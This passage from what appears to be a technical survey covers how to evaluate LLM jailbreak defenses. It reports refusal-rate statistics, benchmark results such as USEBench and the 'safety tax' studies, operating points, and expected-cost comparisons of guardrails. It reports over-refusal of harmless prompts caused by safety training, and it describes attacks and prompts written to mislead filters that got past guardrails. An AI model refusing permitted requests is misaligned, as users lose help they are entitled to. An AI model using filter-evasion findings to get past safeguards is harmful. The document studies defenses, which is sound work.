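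Consistency matters to users because they can rephrase. Suppose one defense refuses every wording of 10% of harmless questions, and another refuses each wording of every question with a 10% chance. Both have a benign refusal rate of 10%. After one rephrasing, the first still refuses 10% of the questions and the second only 1%. (An inconsistent defense may also give attackers more to gain from rephrasing.)

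### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Even a very low benign refusal rate can produce many more false alarms than correct blocks if attacks are rare. Let π be the share of requests that are attacks, d the share of attacks that the filter detects, and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks. Then

share of blocked requests that are harmless = f(1 − π) / (f(1 − π) + dπ)

Suppose a filter detects 95% of attacks and blocks 0.05% of harmless requests. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, 10 million requests will include 100 attacks, and the filter will block 95 of them. It will also block about 5,000 harmless requests, so about 98% of the requests it blocks will be harmless.

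| Frequency of attacks | Attacks blocked per 10 million requests | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 5,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 4,995 | 34% |
| 1 in 100 | 95,000 | 4,950 | 5% |

The filter is the same in every row. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests, only about one block in 2,000 would be a false alarm, but that figure is almost useless for estimating false alarms in production.

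Better detection barely helps when attacks are this rare. Even if the filter caught all 100 attacks, 98% of the requests it blocked would be harmless. For half of the blocks in the top row to be correct, the filter would have to block fewer than one in 100,000 harmless requests. Developers can usually reduce false blocks by changing the filter's threshold, but the filter will then miss more attacks.

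The filter can still be a good one, since someone who sends 50 harmless requests a day would be wrongly blocked only about once every 40 days. But a single block is weak evidence that a user is an attacker, so a provider that suspended accounts after one block would mostly suspend innocent people.

Production traffic is easier to interpret when attacks are rare. In the top row, the filter blocks 0.051% of all requests, almost exactly its false-block rate of 0.05%. A provider with good evidence that attacks are this rare can estimate its false-block rate from the total number of blocks without labeling each one.

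### How many prompts a test needs

Refusal rates from small samples are imprecise. If a system refuses a share p of n prompts, the Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Measured refusal rate | 50 prompts | 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 1.6% to 2.4% |
| 10% | 4.3% to 21.4% | 9.2% to 10.9% |

One refusal in 50 prompts is consistent with a true refusal rate of either 1% or 10%. If a system refuses none of n prompts, a rough upper limit on the true rate is 3/n, which is 6% for 50 prompts and 0.06% for 5,000. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 prompts with no refusals.

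The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but OR-Bench and Anonto and colleagues' set contain groups of up to five prompts that share an origin, and a model may respond the same way to every prompt in a group. If it always did, 5,000 prompts in groups of five would provide only as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The interval also covers only chance variation, so a sample of 5,000 mathematics questions would give a very precise refusal rate that is useless for predicting refusals of medical questions.

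Added refusals have their own margin of error. If the defense causes b new refusals and c new answers among n prompts, the added refusals are (b − c)/n, and the standard error is approximately

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

On LLaDA-8B, Self-Reminder raised the number of XSTest refusals from 22 to 37 out of 180. The 95% interval for this increase is about 4 to 12 percentage points if Self-Reminder caused 15 new refusals and no new answers, and about 2 to 15 points if it caused 25 new refusals and 10 new answers. The increase is probably real in both cases, but readers need the counts of new refusals and new answers to know how precisely the test measured it.

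## Capability losses and running costs

Testers can measure capability loss, or how much a defense worsens answers, by running the same tasks with and without the defense. They measure added refusals the same way. But no single test detects every kind of damage.

### How defenses damage answers

If a defense adds a safety reminder to the prompt, the model may start discussing the reminder or lose track of the format the user asked for. SmoothLLM, a defense that changes random characters in the prompt to break up attacks, could also change a variable name in a user's code. Retraining could make the model worse at mathematics or programming, because it adjusts weights that the model also uses for those tasks.

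An output filter that checks an answer as the model writes it can cut the answer off partway. If an AI agent is moving files between two servers, stopping partway may be worse than refusing at the start. A defended model may also answer in full but add unnecessary warnings.

| Damage | Tests likely to detect it | Tests likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion from altered prompts | Knowledge questions with a required answer format, coding tasks | Counts of refusals |
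| Weaker reasoning | Hard mathematics, science and coding problems | Simple factual questions, casual conversation |
| Interrupted output | Long coding and agent tasks, scored on the finished result | Multiple-choice questions with short answers |
| Needless caveats | Comparisons of whole answers by people or a model | Any test that scores only the final answer |

Most benchmarks mark a refusal as a wrong answer. If testers also report a refusal rate, the same refusal counts against the defense twice, so they should record refused, unfinished and incorrect answers separately.

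### USEBench

Mai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, built a benchmark called USEBench to measure accuracy, security and over-refusal together. It has three parts:

- 570 knowledge questions, ten from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. The prompt specifies an answer format, and a response in any other format counts as wrong.
- 3,000 attack prompts, made by applying six jailbreak methods to harmful requests from AdvBench.
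- 500 borderline requests from PHTest, half labeled harmless and half controversial.

The researchers tested seven defenses on seven models: two versions of Mistral-7B, Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. For the two retraining defenses they used retrained models that other teams had already published, so SafeUnlearn covers only two models and CST only one. These are averages of the published rates, with each defense compared to the same models undefended:

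| Defense | Models | Accuracy, without → with | Borderline requests refused, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter (blocks improbable text) | 7 | 51% → 51% | 15% → 15% |
| SmoothLLM (changes characters) | 7 | 51% → 51% | 15% → 24% |
| Self-Reminder (adds a safety reminder) | 7 | 51% → 51% | 15% → 40% |
| PAT (adds a learned suffix) | 7 | 51% → 44% | 15% → 30% |
| ICD (adds an example of a refusal) | 7 | 51% → 46% | 15% → 38% |
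| SafeUnlearn (retrains the model to forget harmful knowledge) | 2 | 33% → 50% | 9% → 41% |
| CST (retrains on artificial safety examples) | 1 | 66% → 62% | 19% → 95% |

Self-Reminder cut the average attack success rate by 16 percentage points, SmoothLLM by 13, ICD by 8 and PAT by 7. The perplexity filter had no effect on attacks, accuracy or refusals, because modern jailbreaks are mostly readable text. SafeUnlearn gave the best protection on its two models. CST slightly raised attack success on Llama 3, which already resisted more than 95% of attacks.

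Llama 2 lost the most accuracy, falling from 31% to 2% with PAT. That is a drop of 29 percentage points, or about 94% of the answers it had been getting right, though Mai and colleagues call it a 29% decrease. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so lost knowledge alone can't explain a score of 2%, and Llama 2 must usually have failed to give an answer in the required form. With ICD it scored 3%, possibly because it was refusing the harmful example in ICD's own text instead of responding to the user, as the researchers found it did on the borderline requests.

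The format rule can also make a defense look beneficial. SafeUnlearn raised one Mistral model's accuracy score from 18% to 50% because the retrained model followed the format more often. The score is a poor measure of what a model knows, though it is useful to someone whose software has to read the answers automatically.

The judge, a version of Qwen2.5-32B, sorted responses to the harmful and borderline requests into full compliance, full refusal and a mix of the two. Mai and colleagues counted a mixed response to a harmful request as compliance, because an apology followed by instructions still helps the attacker. They counted a mixed response to a borderline request as a refusal, because the objection makes the answer harder to use.

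Each choice is reasonable, and each is the less favorable one for the defense. Suppose a defense makes a model begin every answer with a refusal and then answer as before. Its attack success rate would not improve, but its refusal rate on harmless requests would rise to 100%, even though users would still get the answer. Publishing the number of responses in each of the three categories would let readers see this.

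### What safety training costs reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and training them to refuse can make that working less accurate. Researchers call the loss a safety tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it as

safety tax = max(0, accuracy before − accuracy after)

The formula counts a gain as zero, so noisy scores can inflate the average tax. If safety training has no real effect, but measured accuracy rises 2 points on half of the benchmarks and falls 2 points on the other half, the average tax is 1 point instead of zero. Averaging the signed changes avoids this.

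*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the term, fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 safety examples and tested it on competition mathematics, other mathematics problems and graduate-level science. With short, fixed refusals, average accuracy fell from 63.40% to 32.49%, below the 40.76% that the underlying model had scored before any reasoning training. Examples from SafeChain, which reason about the request before refusing, lowered accuracy by only 7.09 points. However, they cut the share of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully only from 60.4% to 30.8%, while the short refusals cut it to 0.8%.

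A loss of accuracy does not always bring more safety. On another model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered science accuracy by 8 points, while harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. On a DeepSeek model, it lowered science accuracy by only 1.01 points, or two questions out of 198. Huang and colleagues suggest that this model lost less accuracy because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples.

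Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested that idea by having the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. For the short refusals, they report a 30.2-point improvement in reasoning accuracy over training on the original examples, from 18.5% to 48.7%. This was still 9.1 points below the 57.8% scored by the model with no safety training. Rewriting preserved most of the protection, with average safety scores of 96.3% for the rewritten examples and 99.5% for the originals.

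Some of the loss in that study may come from the model failing to give an answer. After training on one of the other safety datasets, the model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, which is lower than guessing would score, since the questions have at most ten options. The tests also limited the reasoning and answer to a combined 5,000 tokens, so a model that reached the limit before answering would get no credit, even if its reasoning was sound.

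Other researchers have found almost no loss. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three models on the short refusals using LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Accuracy in mathematics, science and coding stayed close to the original, dropping slightly in some tests and rising in others. Retraining all the weights instead caused clear losses. The safety tests used only plain harmful requests, so they didn't measure how well the refusals withstand jailbreaks.

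LoRA doesn't guarantee a small capability loss. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports a significant drop in reasoning scores after LoRA training on SafeChain examples. Mixing safety examples into the reasoning training may also limit the damage. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), as few as 50 such examples gave a model a low attack success rate without lowering its reasoning scores.

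Safety training can leave a model's mathematics score almost unchanged and still make it refuse many more harmless prompts. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on short refusals using LoRA. Its average reasoning score fell only from 74.47% to 74.29%, but its refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 0.8% to 32.0%. Someone who tested the model only on mathematics, science and attack success would have missed this increase. For the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, refusals of the same prompts rose from 5.2% to 83.6%.

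Sun and colleagues' results have a similar problem. Their method compares the weight changes that would improve safety with those that would improve reasoning, and removes the part of the safety update that conflicts. Average accuracy on mathematics, coding and knowledge changed by less than 1 point on their 7B and 14B models. However, the safety scores reported for the 7B model match those of a version that refused 47.67% of harmless prompts, up from 4.67% before training, so the main reasoning results probably come from that version. A second version, also trained on harmless examples, refused 22.33% and scored about 3 points lower on safety.

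In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) compared two training methods on VibeThinker-3B. Their own method, ESPG, tries small random changes to the weights and moves toward those that score best. It cut the share of unsafe responses from 15.4% to 9.9%, and the model solved one fewer of 200 mathematics problems. With GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, the model solved ten fewer, and the unsafe share was almost unchanged at 15.2%. The two runs used different amounts of training data, so the difference may not be due to the methods. Latif, Dailey and colleagues did not run an over-refusal test, which they acknowledge is necessary.

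| Study | Model and safety training | Reasoning score before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B, short refusals | 63.40% | 32.49% | −30.91 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B, SafeChain | 63.40% | 56.31% | −7.09 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B, short refusals | 57.8% | 18.5% | −39.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B, rewritten refusals | 57.8% | 48.7% | −9.1 |
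| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, short refusals with LoRA | 74.47% | 74.29% | −0.18 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, SAVeR² | 65.50% | 64.82% | −0.68 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, SAVeR² | 73.35% | 73.84% | +0.49 |
| Latif and colleagues | VibeThinker-3B, ESPG | 93.0% | 92.5% | −0.5 |
| Latif and colleagues | VibeThinker-3B, GRPO | 93.0% | 88.0% | −5.0 |

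Each study used its own benchmarks, so only the changes can be compared, and only roughly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause. That claim now looks too strong for reasoning scores, since several methods have kept them within a point of the original. An inevitable loss of general usefulness is harder to rule out, because the studies with the smallest reasoning losses either found large increases in over-refusal or did not measure it.

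### Delay, memory and compute

The running costs of a defense also need a baseline. In their survey of filters, Wang and colleagues use the first two of these definitions:

Extra delay = average response time with the defense − average response time without it

Memory overhead = peak GPU memory with the defense − peak GPU memory without it

Relative compute = computation with the defense / computation without it

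A defense can have low overhead on one measure and high overhead on another. SmoothLLM needed no extra GPU memory in the survey's tests, but it makes the model process several altered copies of each prompt. A filter that runs at the same time as the main model adds computation but may add no delay.

A filter can shorten response times on attacks, because blocking a request early saves the time needed to answer it. Tests on harmless requests are a better guide to the delay users will notice. Output filters were slower than input filters using the same detector, since they had to wait for the answer. If an app normally displays answers word by word, testers should also measure the delay before the first word.

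A percentage overhead is meaningless without its denominator. Suppose a filter uses 2 units of computation per request:

| Compared with | Its computation | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| A small model | 10 units | 20% overhead |
| A large model | 200 units | 1% overhead |
| An older filter | 50 units | 96% saving |

All three results are correct for the same filter. The 40-fold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report is of the third kind.

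A large percentage increase can also be small in absolute terms. Huang and colleagues found that training on SafeChain took 47% longer than training on short refusals, but the difference was between 15 and 10 minutes on eight GPUs. It used only 3% more memory, an increase of 15 gigabytes. Training also happens once, whereas a filter uses computation on every request, so a provider choosing between them needs to estimate how many requests the system will handle.

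A cost calculation should include everything the defense uses. Latif and colleagues estimate that ESPG took about 16% less computation than GRPO, but this leaves out the large commercial model that graded the training responses. ESPG generated 90,000 responses and GRPO 19,200, so including the grading could reverse the comparison. The researchers say their estimate does not establish that ESPG costs less overall.

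### Composite scores

To rank defenses, Mai and colleagues combine the three parts of USEBench into one number:

USEIndex = ∛(accuracy × (1 − attack success rate) × (1 − refusal rate))

The score is a geometric mean, so a system that refuses everything scores zero, however secure it is. Undefended models scored 0.63. Among the defenses, SafeUnlearn scored highest at 0.65 and CST lowest at 0.31. The other five scored between 0.59 and 0.64.

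The researchers averaged each defense's results over whichever models they had tested it on, so the ranking compares scores from different sets of models. CST's score comes only from Llama 3, which would score about 0.80 undefended, so CST did even more damage than a comparison with 0.63 suggests. SafeUnlearn's first place depends on the Mistral model's improved formatting. If accuracy on SafeUnlearn's two models had stayed at the undefended 33%, its score would have been about 0.57, placing it sixth of the seven.

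Even with identical models, the ranking depends on the weights. Consider two invented defenses that leave accuracy at 60%:

| | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 5% | 30% |
| Refusal rate on borderline prompts | 40% | 10% |
| Score with equal weights | 0.70 | **0.72** |
| Score with half the weight on security and a quarter on each of the others | **0.75** | 0.72 |

Defense B scores higher than Defense A when the criteria have equal weights, but lower when security counts for half the score. A company whose model could help with weapons research might reasonably choose A, and a company running a cooking assistant might choose B.

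The choice of test prompts works like an unstated weight in the score. If the testers replaced the borderline prompts with ordinary ones, and A refused 1% of those and B 0.5%, A would beat B by 0.83 to 0.75 with equal weights.

Wang and colleagues ranked 13 versions of filters and similar defenses by averaging five measures: attack success, the share of attacks that the defense itself missed, false blocks, delay and memory. They rescaled each measure so that the best defense got 1 and the worst got 0. When used as an input filter, GuardReasoner, which reasons about a request before judging it, had the lowest attack success rate (13.5%) but came last overall because it was slow and used a lot of memory. SmoothLLM finished one place above it, even though attacks succeeded more often with SmoothLLM (30.3%) than with no defense (23.7%). If only attack success and false blocks count, with equal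 weights, the version of GuardReasoner that filters outputs moves from eleventh place to first.

A composite score can also have a misleading name. Lee and colleagues report a "safety average" that combines three rates of harmful responses with the refusal rate on harmless prompts, so lower is better. For Qwen3-4B, training on short refusals reduced harmful responses on all three tests, but the extra refusals of harmless prompts outweighed this improvement and worsened the average from 22.58% to 26.11%.

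Researchers should first report a defense's attack success rate, refusal rate, accuracy and running costs separately, each measured against the same baseline. A single score combining these results is also useful. It prevents researchers from promoting a low attack success rate while leaving out the refusals that produced it, makes a long list of defenses easier to sort, and gives developers the one number they need to tune a defense automatically. But the score depends on someone's judgment of how many refusals a prevented attack is worth, and readers can't replace that judgment with their own unless they have the separate results. Researchers who also want a composite score can publish its weights and show whether the ranking survives reasonable changes to them.

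## Competing defenses as the baseline

A defense can greatly improve on the undefended model and still be a poor choice, because an older defense, or one that needs less compute, might do better. Researchers therefore have to test competing defenses too. The developers of a new defense have a lot of control over the result, because they usually pick the competing defenses, install them, choose their settings and decide which attacks to test them against.

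### What a fair contest needs

The baselines should include the best defenses available, whatever their type. *JPU* (2026) presents a defense that retrains a model to unlearn harmful knowledge, and compares it only with three other unlearning defenses. This comparison can show which of the four is best, but someone running a chatbot also needs to know whether a ready-made filter would stop more attacks.

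Competing defenses also go out of date. Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, has had several versions. Wang, Ji and colleagues tested one built on Llama 2. As an output filter, it cut average attack success on Vicuna-13B from 64.9% to 50.3%, a relative reduction of 22%. Luo and Han tested Llama Guard 3 on Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5 and found an average relative reduction of 67%. The two studies used different attacks and judges, so the version may explain only part of the gap. Still, by citing only the 22% figure, a paper could claim that a new filter with a 50% reduction beats "Llama Guard".

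Researchers should also run each rival defense as its developers intended. In-Context Defense adds examples of refusals to the prompt. Its developers use one or two examples, but Luo and Han used ten. Luo and Han also ran SmoothLLM by inserting random characters, while Wang, Ji and colleagues swapped characters. Neither team was promoting a competing method, but a team with its own defense to promote could try several versions of a rival and report the weakest.

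An odd result for a competing defense is a reason to check how the testers ran it. In Wang, Ji and colleagues' tests on Llama-3, one multi-turn attack succeeded 22.7% of the time with no defense and 89.3% with SmoothLLM. SmoothLLM looks worse than no defense on that model only because of this attack. Over the other eight attacks, the average success rate is 23.0% with SmoothLLM and 23.8% without it. The researchers suggest that SmoothLLM's character changes mainly help against one type of attack, but that would not explain why another type became almost four times as successful. One possible cause is an error in running or scoring the defense on multi-turn attacks.

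Commercial models are also difficult to use as baselines because their providers' safeguards can affect their scores. *GuardReasoner* (2025) compares a new filter with general-purpose models available only through a provider's servers. These services often rejected the test request itself, and the researchers counted each rejection as a verdict of "harmful". This raises the commercial model's score on harmful prompts and lowers it on harmless ones.

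Equal tuning means giving every defense the same chance to run at its best settings. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the competing defenses' default thresholds in its main results, although other thresholds would have given different numbers of missed attacks and false alarms. The new detector also performed better in the appendix's full comparison across thresholds, so its lead did not depend on the defaults, but the main results alone don't show this.

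Choosing a random seed, which fixes the random choices a program makes, is a less obvious kind of tuning. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's internal representation with stored examples of harmless and harmful prompts. MTK's developers released it with one seed for each of four models. Out of about 50 seeds, the released one ranked second on one model and first on the other three. Seeds picked at random would all rank in the top two about once in 400,000 tries, although Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the developers picked them. If a detector's score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the best of 50 seeds will typically score almost 7 points above average. Comparing that seed with a rival's ordinary one could make one of two equally good detectors look clearly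 better.

All the defenses in a comparison should protect the same model. On Llama-3, Wang, Ji and colleagues found almost equal attack success rates for two guardrails, GradientCuff (14.8%) and the version of SelfDefend that analyzes the intent of a request (15.0%). On Vicuna, the rates were 41.1% for GradientCuff and 19.9% for SelfDefend. GradientCuff uses signals from inside the protected model, so it probably works less well when that model has had little safety training. It looks competitive with SelfDefend on Llama-3 but far behind on Vicuna, so the developers of either defense could cite only the result that favors theirs.

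Competing defenses should also face the same attacks and the same judge, and none should have an advantage with that judge. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, used people to judge attacks because a defense can get a perfect score by using an automated judge as its own filter. The filter would block every answer the judge counts as harmful, including harmless ones it flags by mistake, and let through any harmful ones it misses. A filter trained on the judge's verdicts would have a smaller advantage of the same kind.

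Finally, attackers need the same query budget against each defense. When Luo and Han sent plain harmful requests to undefended Vicuna, the success rate rose from 58% with 5 attempts per goal to 98% with 80.

### Operating points

A filter usually gives each request a score and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. The threshold determines the filter's operating point, the combination of attacks missed and harmless requests refused. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, so a higher detection rate can come from a stricter setting instead of a better filter. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), which compares guardrails ranging from a simple statistical classifier to large language models, reports that those based on language models generally detected more attacks but also had more false positives.

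Picture a graph with benign refusals along the bottom and missed attacks up the side. In the top left corner, the filter blocks nothing, so it refuses no harmless requests and misses every attack. In the bottom right corner, it blocks everything. Changing the threshold moves the filter along a curve between these corners. The curve is a straight diagonal line for a filter that blocks at random, while a good filter's curve drops steeply near the left edge and then stays close to the bottom. If one filter's curve is below another's all the way along, it is better at every refusal rate. But the curves can also cross, as in this invented example:

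| Benign refusal rate | Attacks missed by A | Attacks missed by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | 30% |
| 1% | 10% | 20% |

Suppose defense A misses half as many attacks as defense B when both refuse 1% of harmless requests, but twice as many when both refuse 0.1%. If A's developers compare its result at 1% with B's published result at 0.1%, they will report that A misses only 10% of attacks and B misses 30%, without mentioning that A refuses ten times as many harmless requests.

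Tehabsim and colleagues compared MTK with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one layer of the model's internal activity, and found that the better detector on Llama-3 depended on the false-positive rate. With thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate, MTK detected 74.2% of attacks on average and the probe detected 68.3%. At 1%, MTK detected 17.4% and the probe detected 41.6%. The attacks were fixed prompts from earlier work, so neither detector faced an attacker who knew about it.

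Many papers summarize the whole curve with AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless request. MTK's AUROC was 0.962 and the probe's was 0.938. Anyone choosing by AUROC would have picked MTK, even for a product that could tolerate only 1% false positives. AUROC gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%, including rates that no provider would accept.

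Small differences in the operating point can also affect a comparison between defenses. On Llama-2, MTK detected 11.4% of one family of attacks when it blocked 5.4% of harmless prompts, and 100% when it blocked 7.6%. A competing defense that blocked 7.6% of harmless prompts could look far better on this family than MTK at 5.4% for that reason alone.

The threshold depends on the harmless prompts that testers use to set it. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK to block 5% of a curated set of instructions, it blocked between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' prompts, depending on the model. On Llama-2, MTK detected 96.5% of attacks with the threshold set on curated instructions, but 57.0% with the threshold set on real prompts. Setting one defense's threshold on curated instructions and another's on real traffic would give the first a large hidden advantage in catching attacks.

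Some defenses have no adjustable threshold. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tests Llama Guard 3 with its standard "safe" or "unsafe" answer. The filter caught 85% of violations and blocked 9% of harmless items in one set, and caught 54% of attacks and blocked 10% of harmless items in another. Testers can still compare such a filter fairly with an adjustable one by setting the latter to the same false-positive rate.

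*BioFirewall* (2026) uses this approach in biosecurity screening. Under one scoring rule, Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 28.1% of the hazardous items and 1.5% of the harmless ones. At the same false-positive rate, a specialized classifier flagged 92.1% of the hazardous items. The gap is large, but its exact size depends on about five false positives because the test had only 362 harmless items.

Retrained models also have operating points, although changing them takes another round of training. Wang, Hughes and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-3.5, with attacks making up 11%, 15% and 16% of the training data. More attack data made the model harder to jailbreak but also made it refuse more harmless requests.

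Even with a fixed threshold, error rates can be calculated incorrectly. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports that the published code for a set of text classifiers estimated error rates by interpolating between thresholds instead of counting errors. One classifier's reported false-positive rate was 50%, but direct counting gave 23 of 1,500, or 1.5%. Direct counting changed the false-positive rate in 19 of the 21 configurations. A team that copied the 50% figure into its comparison would have dismissed a competing classifier that made very few false alarms.

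### Two ways of matching defenses

To compare defenses at the same benign refusal rate, testers pick a rate, such as 1%, and adjust each defense until it refuses that share of a set of harmless requests. They then check the rate on harmless requests not used in the adjustment, and compare how many attacks succeed against each defense. The rate should count all of the system's refusals, including the model's own.

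Setting a threshold to a chosen false-positive rate requires a large set of harmless requests. With 200 requests, a 5% threshold depends on the ten highest scores, and a 1% threshold depends on only two. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that, by chance alone, a 5% threshold set on 200 requests could have an actual false-positive rate as high as about 9%.

The other approach is to make every defense block all the test attacks, then compare how many harmless requests each one refuses. Wang, Hughes and colleagues did this in December 2024 for a single forbidden subject, making bombs. They set each filter's threshold at the lowest harm score of any successful jailbreak, so that the filter would block all of them. They then measured the share of ordinary AlpacaEval requests that the filter would refuse at that threshold. If the share was above 5%, they considered the defense broken.

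The table gives results for three of the five kinds of attack. The last row shows the researchers' own filter, a language model that reasons through a checklist before giving its verdict.

| Filter | 321 existing jailbreaks | Automated attack | Prompt written to mislead the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-2, short instructions | 0% | 5.83% | 37.88% |
| LlamaGuard-2, full instructions | 0% | 6.45% | 36.52% |
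| HarmBench, Mistral version | 0% | 0.35% | 30.68% |
| HarmBench, Llama version | 0% | 0.25% | 65.09% |
| HarmBench, GPT-4o version | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| New filter | 100% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Every filter failed against at least one kind of attack. The new filter caught all but one of the 321 jailbreaks. It has no adjustable threshold, so the only way to make it block the remaining one was to block everything, which is why its figure is 100%.

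The new filter would do much better in a comparison at a fixed refusal rate. At its normal setting, it refuses about 1 in 805 AlpacaEval requests (0.12%) and misses 1 of the 321 existing jailbreaks (0.3%). Whether the filter looks excellent or useless therefore depends on the method of matching.

Requiring a defense to block every attack makes sense if one success could be disastrous, but the result depends entirely on the hardest attack in the test. Suppose a filter gives 99 of 100 attacks a score above 0.9 and the last one a score of 0.2. If 0.5% of harmless requests score above 0.9 and 30% score above 0.2, blocking 99 attacks means also blocking 0.5% of harmless requests, and blocking all 100 means blocking 30%. Adding attacks to the test can raise that percentage but never lower it. A good filter can also get a bad result if the judge mistakes a single harmless answer for a successful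 jailbreak.

The 5% limit is also lenient. AlpacaEval contains ordinary requests, and refusing one in twenty of them would be too much for most chatbots. Passing this test shows that the filter can still separate the attacks from ordinary requests, but not that users would accept it.

Testers can set a limit on missed attacks that is stricter than average performance but above zero. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) sets a maximum share of missed attacks and searches for the filter instructions that let through the largest number of harmless requests. With a limit of 1%, one unusual attack among several hundred would no longer decide the result.

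### Expected cost

Matching keeps one error rate equal, but a provider choosing between real products may have to accept a difference in both. The choice then depends on how common attacks are and how much each kind of error costs. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) lists the main things to count: harmful output that gets past the guardrail, false positives, lower answer quality and delay. Leaving aside quality and delay, the expected cost per request is

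expected cost = π × ASR × H + (1 − π) × f × C

where π is the share of requests that are attacks, H is the harm from one successful attack, f is the benign refusal rate, and C is the cost of one false refusal.

Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and any attack that gets past a defense succeeds. A million requests then include 100 attacks. At a 1% refusal rate, defense A lets 10 attacks succeed and causes about 10,000 false refusals. At a 0.1% refusal rate, defense B lets 30 succeed and causes about 1,000. The table gives the total harm from each defense, counting one false refusal as one unit.

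| Harm from one success | A at 1% refusals | B at 0.1% refusals | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11,000 | 4,000 | B |
| 10,000 | 110,000 | 301,000 | A |

The two cost the same when a successful attack is as bad as about 450 false refusals. More generally, A is the better choice when

H / C > (1 − π)(f for A − f for B) / (π × (ASR for B − ASR for A))

If attacks were ten times as common, the break-even point would fall to about 45. Two providers facing different attack rates could therefore correctly choose different defenses based on the same accurate test results.

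The formula is less useful when people can't agree on H. A rude joke and instructions for a weapon can both count as one success, but they should not have the same weight. A provider can use separate formulas for different kinds of harm, or set a limit on the most serious kinds and minimize the formula's result within that limit. The attack success rate also has to reflect the number of attempts a real attacker would make. If one person sends 50 versions of the same request, the formula should not count them as 50 unrelated attacks.

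### Thirteen guardrails on two models

In June 2025, Wang, Ji and colleagues tested nine guardrails, four of them in two versions, against the same nine attacks on Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B. They measured security, efficiency and utility, the last by false positives on 805 requests from AlpacaEval and 1,000 from OR-Bench. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

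These are some of the average attack success rates:

| Guardrail | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 64.9% |
| GuardReasoner, checking inputs | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| GuardReasoner, checking outputs | 14.1% | 19.2% |
| WildGuard, checking inputs | 14.3% | 18.5% |
| WildGuard, checking outputs | 15.8% | 22.5% |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 34.3% |
| Llama Guard, checking outputs | 22.5% | 50.3% |

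The input version of GuardReasoner came first on both models, which is good evidence that it works well against these attacks. Prompt Guard's results depended much more on the model, even though the filter let through 59.7% of attacks on Llama-3 and 59.6% on Vicuna. Llama-3 refused more of the attacks that got through. A paper that tested Prompt Guard only on Llama-3 would attribute some of the model's own refusals to the filter.

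The averages also combine attacks with very different success rates. One multi-turn attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against almost every guardrail on Llama-3, and 64% of the time against GradientCuff, which did best against it. Including this attack makes GuardReasoner's input version and GradientCuff look almost equal on Llama-3, with average attack success rates of 13.5% and 14.8%. Without it, the averages are about 3.7% and 8.6%.

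Wang, Ji and colleagues compared guardrails without matching their refusal rates. On OR-Bench's harmless prompts, one version of SelfDefend had a false-positive rate of 22.1%. WildGuard blocked more than 10% of these prompts when it checked inputs, but fewer than 5% when it checked outputs. On Llama-3, the attack success rate was 1.5 percentage points lower with the input check, but this could simply be because that check was stricter. GradientCuff had the highest false-positive rate on ordinary AlpacaEval requests, at 8.3%.

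The guardrails also compared differently on speed. Most added no more than about half a second to harmless requests, but GuardReasoner's input version and GradientCuff were much slower.

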